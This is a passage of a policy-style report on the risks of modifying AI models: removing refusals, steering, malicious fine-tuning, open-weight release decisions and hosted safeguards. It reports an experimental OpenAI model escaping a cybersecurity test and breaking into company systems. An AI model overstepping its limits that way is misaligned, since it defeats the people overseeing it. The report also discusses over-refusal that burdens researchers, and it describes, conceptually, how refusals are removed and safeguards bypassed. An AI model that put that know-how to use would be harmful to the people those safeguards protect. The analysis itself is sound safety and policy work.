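*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the model-testing organisation METR, describes a pilot with a more useful design. Participants all worked on the same harmless programming task, each with one of two models. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours. Because the models had different weights, the result measures progress between models rather than improvement after release. Researchers could use the same design to compare one open-weight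 model with and without tools.

None of these studies measured a dangerous ability in the same weights before and after adding tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Hong and colleagues warn that their modest result does not estimate what models could do with additional tools. A developer who cited that trial as evidence that an open-weight model was safe would be relying on a version that users could soon improve.

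### Old models and current ones

Many experiments on refusals used models several years old, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023. Newer models differ in both their willingness to comply and their competence, and these two differences have opposite effects on the risk of harm.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model would continue bad behaviour that someone else had written as if it were the model's own. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing about 94% of the time, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. A model's release date predicted its behaviour better than its size did. For example, Claude 4.5 Haiku did better than the larger but slightly older Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

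Models have also become more competent. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repeated a test of office tasks from early 2024, when the best model's most common errors were using tools in the wrong format and sending information to the wrong email address. Today's best models almost never make either error, so they may complete harmful tasks that earlier models would have failed by mishandling their tools.

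Results from old models may therefore overstate how willing current models are to help and understate what they could do for someone who overcame their refusals. Tests also become outdated. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology test questions no longer reveal much about what new models can do. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real risks. GovAI recommends new controlled trials with people, ideally every six months.

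## How developers weigh the risk against the benefits

Researchers and companies usually decide what to release before anyone can measure the harm it might do. A research group chooses how much of a safety method to publish, a company whether to let people download a model's weights, and a provider which features its customers can use. Whether they can reverse these decisions matters a great deal. A provider can switch off a feature within hours, but nobody can recall a published file or a downloaded model.

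### Publishing a method

Keeping quiet about reversal would hide very little, because changing a sign is an obvious step, and people who defend models need the details. Goyal and Daumé, for example, found a weakness in steering that 12 earlier papers had not tested for. Outsiders can look for such faults only in published methods.

The case for restraint is strongest for ready-made vectors and patches. A reader who learns from a paper that a model has a refusal direction still has to collect suitable prompts, run them through the model and find out where and how strongly to intervene. With a ready-made vector or patch, that work is already done, so people with much less skill can use it. Copies also survive even if the author later regrets the release.

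Harmful output is also useful for training detectors, which are scorers that flag bad answers, but safety training makes such output rare. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that an unrestricted model's replies make better training material than a safe model's. When they guided an unrestricted Llama model with a scorer trained on the safe model's replies, its share of safe replies rose from 65.3% to 81.0%. With a scorer trained on the unrestricted model's own replies, the share rose to 86.2% instead. The second scorer may have had an advantage because it was trained on replies from the model it was guiding.

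In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (May 2026), Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues tested the idea more directly by steering a model towards bad behaviour to produce training data. They studied four faults: inventing facts, flattering the user, contradicting a supplied document, and toxicity. For each fault, they built steering vectors from 128 pairs of good and bad examples. They then took a detector's usual training data and replaced only the bad answers with steered ones. For comparison, they trained another detector on bad answers obtained by prompting a model to misbehave.

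The table shows the chance that each detector scores a randomly chosen bad answer above a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

| Fault | Original bad answers | Prompted bad answers | Steered bad answers (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Flattering the user | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Contradicting a document | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
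| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

Steering beat prompting for three of the four faults, but the comparison favours steering because the last column takes the best of 28 versions for each fault, while prompting was tried only once. Across the main experiment, only 29 of 112 steered versions did better than prompting, and none did for toxicity. The original examples were always best. Steered answers are therefore a useful substitute when real examples are scarce, if the developer tests several versions.

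Deshpande and colleagues plan to release their code but not the harmful text it produced, so anyone who wants the text will have to use computing power to recreate it. They also argue that misuse is harder than people assume, because steering produced good training data for a detector only when the answers showed the intended fault, made sense and differed from one another. This argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who wants to send one abusive message doesn't need the variety that a detector does.

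Trusca and Allein (2025), in *Mimicking How Humans Interpret Out-of-Context Sentences Through Controlled Toxicity Decoding*, raised toxicity on purpose for a different reason. People often read the same sentence on social media differently, some as harmless and some as hostile, and a moderator might want to predict both readings. The method generates several interpretations of a sentence and adjusts the score of each possible next token as it goes:

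new score = old score ± λ × toxicity of the token

The program uses the plus sign when the interpretation so far is less toxic than its target and the minus sign when it is more toxic. The first target is the toxicity of the original sentence. If an interpretation falls short of the target, the program raises the target by the shortfall. For example, if the sentence scores 0.5 and the first interpretation scores 0.3, the next target is 0.7. The same program can therefore push toxicity up or down, and someone who sets a low target can use it to rewrite a hostile sentence politely.

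Trusca and Allein compared the results with people's written interpretations of Reddit sentences. The full method raised a LLaMA model's score for matching the meaning of the human versions from 86.2 to 91.1. The evidence that it matched their toxicity is much weaker, because the correlation rose only from 0.41 to 0.43 and varied far more than that between runs. In their ethics statement, they accept that the method "intentionally amplifies toxicity" and argue that this can help with filtering harmful language. They made the code public and urged others to use such methods responsibly.

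Han and Takahashi chose a more cautious staged release for their refusal-strengthening patch. A full release lets small companies apply a repair at once and lets anyone check it. A staged release gives reviewers time to find out what an inverted patch would do, but honest users have to wait. It also offers little protection against a skilled person, who could build the patch from the published description. It mainly keeps the finished file away from people who couldn't make their own, so it makes most sense for components that are hard to build and easy to misuse.

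### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

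For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, the model learned to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. In both subjects, the model could take a series of actions and see the results, so the test covered tools as well as changes to the weights.

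OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions behind the decision. One was whether a hostile developer could raise gpt-oss-120b's capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity to "High", a danger level in OpenAI's safety policy. The company's internal safety group concluded that even OpenAI's advanced training methods had not raised it that far. The maliciously trained model also performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High.

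The other question was whether gpt-oss would make open-weight models much more capable in biology. OpenAI found that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly improve what open models could do in biology, but not substantially. They report that these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

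This was a much harder test than checking how often the released model refuses. OpenAI in effect measured the danger of an altered model, which is what Dombrowski and colleagues' safety gap is meant to capture, and it used training resources that few criminals could match. The altered model still didn't reach the High level, which is good evidence that most people couldn't have reached it in August 2025.

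The evidence has limits, though. OpenAI chose the danger level, and a model just below that level can still be harmful. The company also kept the altered models private, which was sensible but prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests on them. The tests measured what the model could do rather than what people could do with its help. Better tools could also make the same weights more useful later.

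Which tasks to test is also an open question. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, a post about a later open model, that no single task holds most cybercriminals back. A private model that helps with many ordinary tasks could therefore change their work a great deal. If this is right, a model could perform well below the best models on difficult security challenges and still be very useful to a criminal group.

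### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is an attempt to estimate marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose fraudsters using existing models defraud 400 people a year, and a new model would raise that to 420. If every fraudster switches to the new model, it will be involved in all 420 cases, but its marginal risk is the 20 additional cases a year. Counting every case that involves the model would greatly overstate the effect of releasing it.

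The harm that would occur without a release changes as other developers publish their own models. In *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, evaluated an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had similar overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar cybersecurity capabilities to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On those measures, closed models were about six months ahead overall and four months ahead in cybersecurity.

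Supporters of open release conclude from this that holding a model back soon stops protecting anyone. Once an equally capable open model is available, malicious people can use it, and restricting the first model mainly affects honest users. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes this point in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. He doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere, and he objects to leaving the most powerful systems with a few companies.

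Critics can reply that a few months are valuable if defenders use them to repair software. Small increases in risk can also add up when many companies judge their releases by marginal risk. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some dangerous ability, and five companies release models that each score three points higher than the last. Each company can truthfully say that its release added little, but the score has risen to 65. A company's decision may also influence the others, so the "harm without the release" is partly a guess about what competitors will do.

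### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai faced this choice in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws by practising in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5.

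Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning about open-weight models with such advanced skills.

The delay gave Z.ai time to test the model and improve its safeguards, but it couldn't make them permanent. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, tested the released model in September and found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, Anthropic found that a version without the safety restrictions complied with every harmful request.

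The debate is also about who should control powerful models. Researchers and businesses want open weights because they can run the models on their own computers, combine and retrain them, and usually pay less, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues that the clearest benefit of open weights is preventing a mass concentration of power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours more caution. Anthropic can screen requests to its hosted models and close accounts, but nobody can do either for a downloaded copy.

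Some commentators think efforts to restrict advanced models have already failed. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that governments should put less effort into guardrails and export bans and more into strengthening computer systems. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without advanced models. This means the models add less risk for any one flaw, but it does less to address the concern that a model could let one person look for many flaws at once.

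### Hosting altered models

Hugging Face has to decide how to handle altered models that other people upload. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels that indicate missing safeguards. The site's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. But a person who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it for any of those purposes.

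In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had explicitly advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same creator, with labels such as "unrestricted", remained on the site, as did other people's models that were openly advertised for attacks. The company did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it treated them differently. A rule based on advertised purpose is easy to avoid, since a creator can change the description without changing the weights.

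Labels can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Han and Takahashi's audit included a small Llama model labelled as having its refusals removed, and its safety score was only 1.9 points below the original's. A site that wanted to judge models by their effects would have to test both whether they comply with harmful requests and whether they are able to carry them out.

Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but considers distributing finished models to everyone a different matter. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one removal tool, replies that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the dispute, Weidmann says that most demand comes from legitimate research, and Woodward agrees that security professionals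 can use such models to investigate flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction helped make removal easier, wants research into ways to let people customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

Removing files from one site would have a limited effect, because companies also sell access to altered models. In October, Wright (2026) reported one such launch in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*. A paid service is convenient for people without powerful computers, but it also has an identifiable owner whom regulators can approach.

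### Who is responsible for a modified model in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and summarise their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. If every customer who changed a model became its provider, thousands of small businesses would take on paperwork meant for large developers.

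The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore use a compute threshold. As a general guide, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Their duties as provider then cover only the modification. If they can't find out how much computation the original took, the threshold is instead a third of the amount that normally makes a model general-purpose, or a third of the higher amount that marks the most powerful models.

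Almost no change discussed so far comes near this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1-8B has eight billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If the furniture shop trains the model once on 10,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each, it uses about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, one millionth of the threshold. Flipping the sign of a scorer involves no training.

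The threshold is a reasonable test of whether someone has made a substantially new model, but it is almost useless for judging safety. The shop could make its chatbot give away addresses, or a debt collector could remove a model's refusals, without becoming a model provider under these guidelines. For small changes like these, legal responsibility depends mainly on how the altered model is used. Data-protection law covers the leaked addresses, for instance, and the Act has separate rules for applications that use models.

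### Features for customers of a hosted model

A provider that keeps a model's weights private can control which changes its customers make, but each control hinders some legitimate work.

Developers can limit customers' access to the model's token probabilities. Reward-augmented decoding works by reweighting the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. If the provider returns only finished text, a customer has to collect whole drafts and choose among them, which takes many drafts when the desired one is rare. As a compromise, the provider could return only the few most likely tokens, which may not include the opening of a harmful answer when the model is nearly certain to refuse. Limiting access also deprives researchers of data that some have relied on, as Qi and colleagues did in their study of refusals.

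A provider that offers fine-tuning can screen the training examples, as Microsoft does. To catch erosion of the model's safety training, it also has to test the tuned model with harmful requests before the customer can use it. Screening can also block safety work, because a company training a hate speech detector needs the kind of examples that the screening looks for.

An external classifier doesn't depend on the model's own refusals, so it can still stop an answer if a search result or a long document weakens them. Providers can also replace the classifier after release, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026 after a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new classifier blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. The figure covers one known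 technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new one.

Anthropic combines classifiers with tiered access, in which different customers get different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products, released in November, are the same model. Fable is open to all customers and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Anthropic is therefore deciding whom to trust with an ability the model already has, and the protection depends on checking applicants well and keeping the weights secure.

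Tiered access can also let a developer release a model sooner. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic at first considered no existing safeguards good enough for a model of this class. Less than three months later, the company released one to the public with restrictions. OpenAI, by contrast, made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive in June.

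Hosting doesn't prevent all serious misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, published in October, reports that someone had used Claude, a hosted model, in ways that could support biological weapons work. A provider can at least close an account and change its filters after discovering such misuse.

### What over-refusal costs researchers

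A filter that catches more dangerous requests usually catches more harmless ones too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with safeguards that sent requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company had set these safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

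A filter that rarely intervenes can still affect many honest people. Suppose 1,000 of a million sessions are malicious and a filter intervenes in 40,000. Even if it catches every malicious session, the other 39,000 are harmless, so more than 97% of its interventions affect people who meant no harm. A weaker answer harms those people less than a refusal does. The burden is also uneven, because a security researcher will trigger a cybersecurity filter far more often than a novelist will.

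Refusals by language models slowed down Hugging Face's investigation of a real attack and didn't stop the attack itself. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the company's systems. Hall reports that commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

Verified access might have helped, but an organisation in the middle of an attack has little time to apply for it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to people who study defence, while academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. Those academics do some of the work of testing whether safeguards hold, and they often use open-weight models instead. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face argues for looking beyond the model to the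 permissions an agent receives and the isolated environment it runs in. A researcher could then examine malicious code with a model that answers freely but has no access to the internet or to anyone else's files.
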